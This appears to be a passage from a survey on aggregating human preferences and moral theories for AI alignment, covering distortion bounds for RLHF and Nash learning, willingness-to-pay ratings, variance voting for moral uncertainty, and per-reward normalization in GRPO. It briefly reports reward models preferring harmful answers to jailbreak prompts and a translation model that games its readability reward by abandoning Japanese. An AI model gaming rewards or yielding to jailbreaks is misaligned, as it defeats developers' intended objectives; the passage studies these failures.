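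Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a real dataset in which raters had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They tested the models on *jailbreak* prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on both halves preferred the harmful answer for 25% of these prompts, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness judgments. To reduce this, they learned a range of scores for each response and ranked responses by the low end of the range. Their best version cut the rate to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness. The range shows where judgments conflict, but it can't show how much more one objective matters than the other because it is also learned from comparisons.

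Halpern and colleagues note that many developers discard even more information by collecting several votes on each pair and keeping only the majority's choice, so a 51% win counts the same as a 99% win. The scores then rank responses by how many of these majority contests they win. Like the Borda Rule, fitted scores are also sensitive to added options, which matters for language models because they can produce many rewordings of the same answer.

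### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility a method can lose. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the method's policy, in the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

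Their model gives every user utilities between 0 and 1. All users follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$, and the results in the table below assume unlimited comparisons. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}} .$$

If users would choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.6 and $D(\beta)$ is about 2.34.

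The proof uses an example with one good response, $a$, and many mediocre ones. Suppose $\beta=4.6$ and 2.3% of users give a utility of 1 to $a$ and 0 to all the others. Everyone else gives 0 to $a$ and 0.01 to each of the others. The minority almost always chooses $a$, and the majority chooses against it slightly more than half the time, so $a$ wins half of its comparisons overall. The other responses also win half of theirs, since everyone is indifferent among them. The data therefore can't distinguish $a$ from the other responses, even though its average utility is 0.023 and that of each other response is 0.0098.

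*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It doesn't fit scores. Instead, it looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture beats, on average, in head-to-head comparisons. Gölz and colleagues prove the bound by enclosing the S-shaped Bradley-Terry curve between straight lines. Let $L=1/4$ be the curve's slope at zero and $\ell=(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12)/\beta$ its average slope from 0 to $\beta$. If $U$ is average utility, then for any two policies $x$ and $y$,

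$$P(x\text{ over }y)-\tfrac12\ \le\ \beta\big(L\,U(x)-\ell\,U(y)\big).$$

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best permitted policy, so the left side is at least zero when $x$ is the Nash policy and $y$ is the best one. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most $L/\ell = D(\beta)$ times the Nash policy's.

The guarantees for standard methods are worse:

| Method | Free to choose any response | Must stay close to the original model |
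|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | $D(\beta)$ | $D(\beta)$ |
| RLHF and DPO | At most $D(\beta)^2$, and at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large | Can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |

If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of RLHF may have no limit at all, whatever $\beta$ is.

The exponential result comes from an example with three responses. Most users love $c$, like $a$ a little and get nothing from $b$, while a tiny minority values only $b$. Nearly all the comparisons involve $c$. Gölz and colleagues choose the size of the minority so that $b$ beats $c$ slightly more often than $a$ does, which gives $b$ a higher score than $a$. If the original model almost never produces $c$, the tuned model can't move far toward it. In practice the tuned model can produce only $a$ or $b$, and it produces $b$ because $b$ has the higher score.

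Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, reply to this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026). They study a version of RLHF that caps the scores, and they attribute the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that raters compare and the responses that the original model tends to produce. In the example, $c$ often appears in the raters' comparisons, but the original model rarely produces it. Without such a mismatch, the distortion of RLHF grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for Nash learning. This is a good reason to have raters compare the model's own outputs, but doing so doesn't remove the loss that no method can avoid.

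All these bounds depend on assumptions about utility scales. Using the same $\beta$ for every user puts their utilities on a shared scale before anyone makes a comparison. To fit the first example into the model, we can divide its utilities by ten, so that 60% of users give 0.1 to X and 0 to Y, and 40% give 0 to X and 1 to Y. Average utility is then 0.06 for X and 0.40 for Y, a ratio of 6.7. On this scale, both RLHF and Nash learning would choose Y if $\beta$ were 4.6, and would choose X only if $\beta$ were above about 16. $D(\beta)$ grows without limit as $\beta$ does, so there is no guarantee when users choose without mistakes.

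Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero utility. In the example with the hidden good response, if we halve everyone's utilities, add 0.5 to them, and double $\beta$, all utilities are still between 0 and 1 and everyone's choice probabilities stay the same. But the averages become 0.511 and 0.505, so the ratio falls from about 2.3 to 1.01. A distortion of 2.34 is therefore alarming only if a utility of 0 means that a response is worth nothing to the user.

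### Giving different people different answers

A chatbot can sometimes avoid the problem by giving different people different answers. In the first example, it could give X to the people who prefer X and Y to the people who prefer Y, without knowing how strongly anyone feels. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) develops a method for doing this when the system knows which of several overlapping groups a user belongs to. The method achieves the bound $D(\beta)$ for every group at once, and can do much better for groups whose members mostly share a favorite.

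Brodkey and colleagues tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated mistake-free comparison from each person for training. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which learns a single policy for the whole population, was worse for some groups than choosing at random. The welfare measure treats ratings as utilities, which assumes that a rating point is worth the same to every coffee drinker. The results also may not carry over to decisions such as setting a health budget, which, unlike a cup of coffee, has to be the same for everyone.

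### Asking raters what an improvement is worth

Comparisons can fail even when there is only one person to satisfy. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) consider a developer choosing between language models. Suppose two models differ on only two prompts. The first model gives a better answer to a medical question, and the second writes a more stylish email. The comparisons record one win for each. A developer who cares more about the medical answer and one who cares more about the email would produce identical data, so any algorithm using only this data must choose the wrong model for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum's main theorem is that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always identify the best available model.

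A defender of the Bradley-Terry model might point out that choice rates revealed strength of preference for the official, but choice rates also depend partly on how easy a difference is to see. Whitfill and Slocum compare a choice between two answers that differ only by an obvious spelling mistake with a choice between sound and dangerous medical advice. Raters would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both cases, even though the spelling mistake is trivial. This objection also applies to the distortion bounds, which assume that choice rates depend only on utility. Most datasets also include only one comparison of each pair, so there is no choice rate to measure.

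Their remedy is to ask for *willingness to pay*, the largest amount a rater would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If a rater would pay $w$ to replace $y$ with $y'$, the developer fits scores by minimizing

$$\sum\big(r(y')-r(y)-w\big)^2 .$$

With enough data, these scores always identify the best model if the amounts are accurate and each extra dollar is worth the same to the rater.

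Whitfill and Slocum collected over 25,000 such judgments from five raters, who said that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than choosing between responses. The amounts look sensible: one rater gave a value of 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures, but only 0.13 to a more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family."

A model trained on the amounts people were willing to pay predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts aren't just noise and that choices alone are a poor substitute for them. It doesn't prove that the amounts measure how much an improvement matters, since a model trained to predict willingness to pay should be better at predicting it.

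The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for raters to say which model they preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on amounts selected the preferred model 90% of the time and DPO 83%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, those rates were 92% and 33%. In a simulation where an existing reward model supplied the true values, training on amounts produced responses with a 50% higher average reward.

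The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a chatbot on the real judgments:

| Measure | DPO | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Only cases where the difference is substantive | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only cases where the difference is stylistic | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

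The new method was about as accurate overall, but it did better on substance and worse on style, which is what one would expect if the amounts tell it where accuracy matters most. (Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decided which differences were substantive.)

### Is a dollar the same for everyone?

Whitfill and Slocum say they are optimizing one developer's preference, and so don't face the problem of combining several people's. But they trained on pooled amounts from five people, who agreed only about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples. Adding up their dollars assumes that money matters equally to everyone. If a dollar matters ten times as much to a poor rater as to a rich one, the poor rater's $5 offer represents as much utility as the rich rater's $50 offer.

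Dividing each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation adjusts for differences in how widely raters' amounts vary. Suppose the first rater's amounts have a standard deviation of $20 and the second's have one of $2. On one question, the first would pay $10 to get X instead of Y, and the second would pay $4 to get Y instead of X. In total dollars, X wins by $6. After the division, the amounts are 0.5 for X and 2 for Y, so Y wins.

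Whether that is an improvement depends on why the first rater's amounts vary so much. If the first rater is richer, dividing is a reasonable correction. If the first rater cares more about the quality of answers, dividing discards the information that the amounts were supposed to provide. The first rater may also have judged a batch with more serious errors, since the raters' batches didn't overlap in the training data. Dividing would then make each serious error count for less because there were so many of them.

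Whitfill and Slocum justify the division on the grounds that positive scaling doesn't change how a reward function ranks models. That is true for each rater separately, but dividing five raters' functions by five different numbers can change the ranking given by their sum. They also report that the rescaled amounts form a smooth distribution with a single peak, and take this as a sign that pooling caused no problems. But rescaling gives every rater the same spread whether or not they care equally, so the distribution's shape can't show whether the scales were right. The rescaling is variance normalization applied to people, and like other uses of that method it needs an argument for giving everyone an equal say.

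The raters also stated these amounts without having to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence that stated and actual willingness to pay usually don't differ much, but most of that research concerns things people are more used to buying than a better chatbot answer.

### Response times and graded answers

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, infer strength of preference from how long a rater takes to decide, without asking about money. They use the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model in psychology, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold $b$ in favor of one option. The evidence drifts toward the better option at a rate $v$, which is the difference in utility. The person chooses that option with probability $\sigma(2bv)$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and takes an average time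 of $(b/v)\tanh(bv)$. With $b=1$, the people who prefer X by 1 unit would take 0.76 units of time on average, and those who prefer Y by 10 units would take 0.1, so the minority's quicker answers would show that they feel more strongly.

Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together can recover the average utility difference, even from anonymous raters who each answer only once. Their method worked on simulated data and on an existing experiment about choices between rewards at different times, whereas estimates from choices alone stayed biased however much data there was. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response times and recovers the sizes of utility differences better than a Bradley-Terry model does, though its advantage shrinks as the times become noisier. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times yet.

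The proof requires every rater to have the same threshold, which Echenique and colleagues equate with assuming a common $\beta$. A cautious rater, who waits for more evidence before answering, might look like someone with weak preferences. The model also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy, which sets its unit of utility. Response times therefore add information, but they don't make two people's utilities comparable unless both people have the same threshold and equally noisy evidence.

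A simpler option is to let raters say whether one answer is slightly or much better than the other. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) fits such labels with a model that learns how large a gap in score each label represents. On new data, its predictions were within one level of the rater's label about 85% of the time. If the model uses the same cutoffs for all raters, though, it treats "much better" as the same amount of improvement for each of them.

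All of these methods assume that raters have a preference with a measurable strength. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that they often don't, especially on the complex and value-laden questions that matter most for alignment, and recommends checking whether a person's attitude is consistent. This could identify answers that people made up on the spot, but it wouldn't show that raters care more about the dangerous medical advice than the spelling mistake, because they would be consistent about both.

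## Training agents on several value functions

The rules discussed so far pick one option from a short list, but a reinforcement learning agent takes many small actions, each of which affects the decisions it faces later. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) gave the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty for such an agent. In it, each moral theory $i$ has a fixed credence $C_i$ and, in place of a reward function, a choiceworthiness function $W_i(s,a,s')$ that evaluates taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$.

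The simplest algorithm trains the agent on the credence-weighted reward $\sum_i C_iW_i$, which is expected choiceworthiness. Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximize this reward, but the agent's choices depend on the theories' units. Suppose a trolley is heading toward $X$ people, and the agent can divert it onto a track with one person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, so it gives −1 to diverting the trolley and −$X$ to doing nothing. Deontology counts only harm that the agent causes, so it gives −1 and 0. With equal credences, the agent diverts the trolley when $X$ is above 2. If we multiply deontology's numbers by ten, the agent diverts it only when $X$ is above 11, which is more people than the experiments put on the track.

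### Two ways to vote

Ecoffet and Lehman therefore looked for algorithms that give theories *proportional say*, meaning that a theory's influence depends on the agent's credence in it and not on the scale of its numbers.

In *Nash voting*, each theory is a separate learner with a budget of votes for the whole episode. At every step it votes for or against each action, which uses up part of its budget. The agent multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no theory could do better by changing only its own votes.

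The credences multiply the votes rather than the budgets so that a theory doesn't gain influence by being split into versions with the same preferences. Suppose that a vote of size $v$ uses $v^2$ of a theory's budget, and that deontology has a credence of 0.4 and utilitarianism 0.6. If the credences were the budgets, deontology could cast $\sqrt{0.4}=0.63$ votes and utilitarianism 0.77. Splitting deontology into two equally credible versions would raise its total to $2\sqrt{0.2}=0.89$, enough to outvote utilitarianism.

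*Variance voting* doesn't let theories choose their votes. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the total choiceworthiness, according to theory $i$, that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its actual policy. Write $\mu_i(s)$ for the average of $Q_i(s,a)$ over the $k$ available actions. Theory $i$'s vote for action $a$ is

$$v_i(s,a)=\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

and the agent takes the action with the largest credence-weighted total, $\sum_i C_i\,v_i(s,a)$. To find $\sigma_i^2$, the algorithm takes the variance of theory $i$'s values over the actions available in each state, written $\sigma_i^2(s)$, and averages it over the states that the agent encounters under its policy. (A tiny constant added to $\sigma_i^2$ prevents division by zero.) For an agent whose only decision was the health budget, this would be ordinary variance normalization, which selects the mix,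 B. Nash voting would select C, because T2 and T3 together have more votes than T1.

Philosophers' arguments for equal variance concern single decisions, so they don't settle whether a sequential agent should equalize the variance in each state or on average. Ecoffet and Lehman derive the average from Nash voting. They require a theory's votes to represent its real preferences, so the votes in state $s$ must have the form $(Q_i(s,a)-\beta_i(s))/\alpha_i$, with one divisor $\alpha_i$ for the whole episode. Votes have a quadratic cost, and each theory has a budget of $nk$ for an episode of $n$ steps. The constant $\beta_i(s)$ can't affect which action wins, so the theory sets it to $\mu_i(s)$, which makes its votes cheapest. It then makes $\alpha_i$ as small as the budget allows:

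$$\sum_s\sum_a\frac{(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s))^2}{\alpha_i^2}=nk
\quad\Longrightarrow\quad
\alpha_i^2=\frac1n\sum_s\sigma_i^2(s),$$

which is the same average variance. A theory therefore casts large votes in states where it has a lot at stake and small ones elsewhere. The derivation assumes that the sequence of states is fixed, which isn't true of an agent whose votes determine where it goes.

### What the agents did

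Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, with $X$ drawn at random between 1 and 10 in each episode. Two of the worlds add a third option:

| World | Option | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double trolley | Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 |
| | Divert the trolley toward two people | −2 | −1 |
| | Do nothing | −$X$ | 0 |
| Doomsday | Divert the trolley toward one person | −1 | −1 |
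| | Do nothing | −$X$ | 0 |
| | Trigger a disaster | −300 | −10 |

In the original problem, with one person on the side track, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, however many people were in danger. Each episode had only one decision, so both theories used all their votes on it. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the second $X$ wasn't revealed in advance, the theories learned to hold back some votes if the first $X$ was low, so the stakes had some effect.

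Variance voting responded to the stakes even when there was only one decision, because its scale comes from an average over many episodes. Normalizing over just the two options in one episode would make the choice depend only on credence. If we simplify each episode to a single choice, the divisors are about 2.6 for utilitarianism and 0.5 for deontology. An agent with equal credences then diverts the trolley when $X$ is above about 6.2, and one with 70% credence in utilitarianism does so when $X$ is above about 3.2. Multiplying deontology's numbers by ten changes neither threshold.

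In the double trolley problem, diverting the trolley is an obvious compromise, but an agent using Nash voting almost never chose it. The agent took the option favored by the theory with more credence, even if that theory's lead was tiny. Ecoffet and Lehman attributed this partly to tactical voting. To test this, they trained the theories against opponents whose preferences varied from episode to episode, and the agent then sometimes compromised. With variance voting, the agent compromised whenever the credences were fairly similar. Under the same simplification as before, it diverts the trolley at equal credences when $X$ is above about 3.3, and it pushes the man only if its credence in utilitarianism is above about 0.8.

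The doomsday world exposed the main weakness of variance voting. Neither theory would ever choose the disaster, but its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously diverted the trolley. Like the wasteful option W in the health budget, the disaster changes the divisors, and it increases utilitarianism's much more than deontology's. In the simplified calculation, the threshold for an agent with equal credences rises from 6.2 people to about 32. Nash voting was immune to this problem. Designers could delete any option that every theory ranks below another, but the option would have to come back if a theory with a small credence favored it. (Arrow's theorem implies that a voting rule has to have some defect of this general kind.)

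A fourth world tested whether the agent could follow a plan. A guard protects the large man, so the agent has to lie to the guard before it can push him. Utilitarianism is indifferent to the lie, and deontology considers it slightly bad. With Q-learning, a standard algorithm that assumes the best possible action at every later step, the agent often lied and then didn't push. Utilitarianism voted strongly for lying because its values assumed that it would also control the next action, and then it lost the next vote. Lying without pushing satisfies neither theory, since it saves no more people than doing nothing and adds a lie. Ecoffet and Lehman avoided the mistake with an algorithm they call *Variance-SARSA*, which updates each theory's values toward

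$$W_i(s,a,s')+\gamma_i\,Q_i(s',a'),$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the theory's discount factor and $a'$ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

These results come from one training run per variant, and Ecoffet and Lehman present them as qualitative. Nash voting was often unstable. Its decisions kept changing during training when an episode contained two double trolley problems, and it's unclear whether any stable equilibrium exists. For unstable runs, Ecoffet and Lehman show the stage of training that they judged best represented the equilibrium. The evidence therefore supports the explanations of why each method fails more strongly than the exact credences at which the method's choices change.

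### A scale that depends on the agent's choices

If the variances in Variance-SARSA stop changing, each theory has a constant weight $w_i=C_i/\sigma_i$, and the agent maximizes $\sum_i w_iQ_i$. Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed that learning the $Q_i$ separately in this way is equivalent to running SARSA on the single reward $\sum_i w_iW_i$. So Variance-SARSA converges if the variances converge.

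But the variances depend on which states the agent visits, and those depend on how it votes. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed an example in which this loop never settles. An agent has equal credence in two theories. At its first decision it can go left, which is better by 100 on the second theory, or right, which is better by 100 on the first. It then faces a second decision, where the two theories agree on the best action but disagree about how much it matters:

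| Route | Gap at the second decision, theories 1 and 2 | Average variance, theories 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 and 20 | 1,252 and 1,300 |
| Right | 20 and 4 | 1,300 and 1,252 |

With two actions, the variance in a state is a quarter of the squared gap between their values. On the left route, theory 1 therefore has variances of 2,500 and 4, which average 1,252. If the agent currently goes left, theory 1 has the lower variance, so its votes count for slightly more and the agent switches to the right. Theory 2 then has the lower variance, and the agent switches back. Going each way half the time would be stable, but Variance-SARSA always picks a single best action. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest a variant that can learn to randomize, and they conjecture that it would always converge. The variances did settle in their experiments.

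Even after training, the exchange rate between two theories can still change when the agent's credences do, because Ecoffet and Lehman had a separate network predict the variances for each set of credences. They trained the agent on many different credences so that designers could change them without retraining it. Gustafsson's argument about plans that are worse on every theory works only against rules whose exchange rate can change, so averaging over states doesn't fully protect variance voting from it.

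### Credences that vary by action

Ecoffet and Lehman's agent has the same credence in a theory whatever it is deciding. *Accounting for Context* lets the credence also depend on the action being considered. In its main example, a small firefighting robot can save only one of two rooms in a burning hospital. One contains insulin, which is scarce because of a military blockade, and the other contains an unconscious patient. The robot predicts that the blockade will continue, so utilitarianism favors saving the insulin. But the robot has little time or computing power, and its prediction is unreliable.

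The initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. For the left room only, the method multiplies the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1, then rescales both credences to add up to 1, which gives 0.13 and 0.87. (A more cautious version takes the smaller of the credence and the factor, which gives 0.2 and 0.8.) The left room is worth 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while the right room is worth 0 and 3. The adjustment lowers the left room's score from 0.6 to 0.13, and the right room keeps its score of 1.2. The robot therefore saves the patient, as it would have without the adjustment.

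In a second example, the adjustment does change the choice. Deontology gives way to a two-level utilitarianism, which uses a simple rule where one applies and calculates consequences where none does. The rule covers only the patient, so limited computing power makes every evaluation unreliable except this theory's evaluation of the right room:

| | Left room: credence | Left room: value | Right room: credence | Right room: value |
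|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Weighted average | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, even though both theories prefer the left room. The paper proves that expected choiceworthiness can violate unanimity in this way under either version of the adjustment. It interprets the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. At the University of California, Berkeley, for example, women had higher admission rates than men within departments but a lower rate overall, because they applied more often to departments that admitted few applicants.

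The comparison explains the arithmetic, but it doesn't justify choosing a room that both theories rank lower. Because the credences differ between options, the method also needs the theories' values to be comparable in level, not just in units. If we add 1 to both of act utilitarianism's values, the scores become 2.8 for the left room and 2.74 for the right, and the robot goes left. A simpler remedy might be to account for the doubt in the forecast, where it arises. A robot that thinks the blockade could well end soon can lower the insulin's value under utilitarianism without changing its credence in utilitarianism.

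### Combining rewards for language models

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, applied normalization to moral judgments in text. They trained three copies of a language model on examples labeled for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. They divided each copy's scores by their standard deviation and added the results, giving each theory equal credence. The combination agreed with commonsense moral judgments 82.3% of the time, compared with 71.5% to 77.1% for the separate copies. Averaging imperfect predictors often improves accuracy whatever they predict, so this result is weak evidence about whether the rule handles moral uncertainty well.

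Developers more often combine rewards for qualities such as accuracy, harmlessness and brevity. The usual method is a weighted sum, in which a high score for one quality can hide a very low score for another. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, change the shape of a reward before adding it. Their transformation has a threshold, a steeper slope below it and diminishing returns above it. After a search over a few settings, they used

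$$f(r)=\begin{cases}\ln(1+r) & \text{if } r>0\\ 2r & \text{if } r\le 0\end{cases}$$

for harmlessness and left helpfulness unchanged. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 for both. The plain sums are both 1. After the transformation, the totals are −1 and 0.91, so the second response wins clearly.

Researchers trained a small model, Gemma 2B, with and without the transformation, and had a larger model compare the answers. Leaving out ties, the larger model preferred the answers from the version trained with the transformation 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% of the time for helpfulness. The method deliberately gives harmlessness more influence when a response is harmful and less when it's already safe, rather than aiming for equal influence between the two values. It also needs a meaningful zero point, which comparisons between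 responses can't supply, so developers have to find a suitable threshold by trial and error.

### Dividing by the spread

Many developers now train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response gets an *advantage*:

$$A_j=\frac{r_j-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)} .$$

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. With a single reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is fairly harmless. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that, in an idealized case with right and wrong answers, GRPO maximizes an increasing function of the probability of a right answer.

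When training with several rewards, developers have usually added them together and then divided the total by its standard deviation. This does not balance the rewards, so the one that varies most has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations are 0.20 and 0.98.

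One experiment trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for how easy the Japanese was to read. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

Ichihara and colleagues normalize each reward separately before adding:

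$$A_j=\sum_i\frac{r_{i,j}-\operatorname{mean}(r_i)}{\operatorname{std}(r_i)} .$$

Two uncorrelated rewards then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage, whatever their units. In the Llama experiment, a separate language model rated the new method's translations better than the original model's 68.8% of the time. It rated GRPO's translations better than the original model's 35.6% of the time.

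This is variance normalization if we treat the responses as options and the rewards as theories with equal credence. Ichihara and colleagues want every reward to contribute evenly, which is nearly the same aim as Ecoffet and Lehman's. One difference is that a response counts toward the variance as often as the model generates it, so each option's weight in the variance changes during training.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also normalizes each reward separately, but its reason is that GRPO can give the same advantages to responses that earned different rewards. Suppose a model generates two responses, and there are two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second response earns both. Normalizing separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so a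 response that earns both rewards gets a larger advantage than one that earns only one. GDPO then rescales the totals across the whole batch of prompts to keep training stable.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on several tasks:

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
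| AIME mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Answers over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Equal variance didn't give the rewards equal influence over what the models learned. In the mathematics experiments, keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right. One model reached a nearly perfect length score in about 100 steps, and its accuracy fell at first. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With that change, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose to 57.7%, and 12.3% of answers exceeded the length limit.

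The weights in these methods also mean something different from credences. A developer who gives accuracy a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.25 wants both, and doesn't think there is a 20% chance that brevity is the only thing that matters. Some newer methods deliberately give rewards unequal influence. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives less weight to rewards the model already earns reliably, and *SAW* (2026) changes the weights during training.

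Normalizing within each prompt also hides how much is at stake, as narrow methods do. If 15 of 16 responses meet the length limit, the remaining one gets an advantage of −3.75 from the length reward. If only eight meet it, the other eight each get −0.97. When scores barely differ, dividing by their standard deviation can magnify noise, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows for GRPO. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that removing the division improved results when the reward was a noisy score learned from comparisons. But in Liu and colleagues' experiment with software tools, a model trained without the division never learned the required format.

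One alternative is to fix the scale in advance. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports that continually updating the means and variances destabilizes training, because they change quickly as the model learns, so it estimates them once and then keeps them fixed. This removes the kind of feedback that prevented Variance-SARSA from converging in Ecoffet and Lehman's example. The drawback is that the exchange rates permanently reflect how the rewards happened to vary in the initial sample.

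### When is a reward a moral reason?

All these methods treat rewards as numbers to add. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask what such a number would have to represent for an agent's behavior to count as moral. One suggestion is that a positive reward is a reason for an action and a negative reward is a reason against it. They see two problems with this. There are usually several reasons for and against an action, but a standard reward function gives it only one number. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it isn't obvious that one can always add them up.

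Alternatively, a reward could measure how good an action is in some respect, but a single number can cover only one respect. Smoking a cigarette, for example, gives pleasure but harms one's health. Knoks and Slavkovik think an agent needs at least a moral reward function separate from the one for its other goals. Without it, they argue, there is no principled basis for calling any of the agent's behavior moral or immoral.

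Knoks and Slavkovik apply this test to an agent that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues trained to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. The agent learned its "ethical" rewards from demonstrations, but these rewards also included points for playing well. They conclude that the agent has no moral reward function, even though it can learn to leave the ghosts alone. A designer who only wants the ghosts to survive may not need to meet this demanding standard, but it would matter to someone who wanted the agent to justify its actions.

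They think more highly of work by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the values by importance. The agent maximizes the most important value first and uses the others only to choose among the policies that remain. (*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) orders moral theories in a similar way, but allows ties.) This leaves room for different kinds of reasons and doesn't need an exchange rate between values. But the ranking is the same in every situation, so it can't represent values whose relative importance varies. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other cases a promise might outweigh a small benefit to a child.

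Having separate reward functions also leaves open how the agent should use them. In the drowning case, the promise is still a reason after the agent decides to save the child, which is why an apology to the friend would be appropriate. Ecoffet and Lehman's theories, by contrast, are rivals. If utilitarianism is correct, deontology's −1 for diverting the trolley was never a reason, and the agent considered it only because it didn't know which theory was true.

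## Gathering evidence about values before acting

The agent with the health budget may not have to choose straight away. It could ask people what they value, study the arguments for T1, T2 and T3, or think more carefully about its options. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information received before a decision never lowers an agent's expected utility. The proof also applies to information about values.

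Suppose a perfectly reliable adviser offers to tell the agent which value function is correct. With the original numbers, the agent would choose A if the answer was T1, and C if it was T2 or T3. Its expected choiceworthiness would be

$$0.45\times10+0.35\times10+0.20\times30=14,$$

which is 4.5 more than it gets by choosing C now. The whole gain comes from finding out whether T1 is correct. An agent that knew T1 was false would choose C anyway, so it would gain nothing by finding out which of the other two was correct.

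To see why the gain can't be negative, let $e$ be the evidence the agent might receive. Then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_x EC(x\mid e)\;\ge\;\max_x\sum_e P(e)\,EC(x\mid e)=\max_x EC(x).$$

On the left, the agent chooses an option after seeing the evidence, while in the middle it commits to one in advance. The left side can't be smaller than the middle because an agent that has seen the evidence can always ignore it. The last step holds because a Bayesian agent's credences after seeing the evidence must average out to its current ones, as *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) shows in detail. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that make a series of decisions.

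The inequality holds for any fixed exchange rate between the value functions, but the size of the gain depends on the rate. If we divide T3's row by ten, the adviser's answer is worth 2.86 instead of 4.5. So the agent can know that free evidence is worth having without knowing how its value functions compare, but it can't tell how much to give up for evidence.

The guarantee also doesn't hold for every decision rule. In Gustafsson's examples, followers of My Favourite Theory would do better to ignore a free new argument and choose the safe option.

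### Refining one's own values

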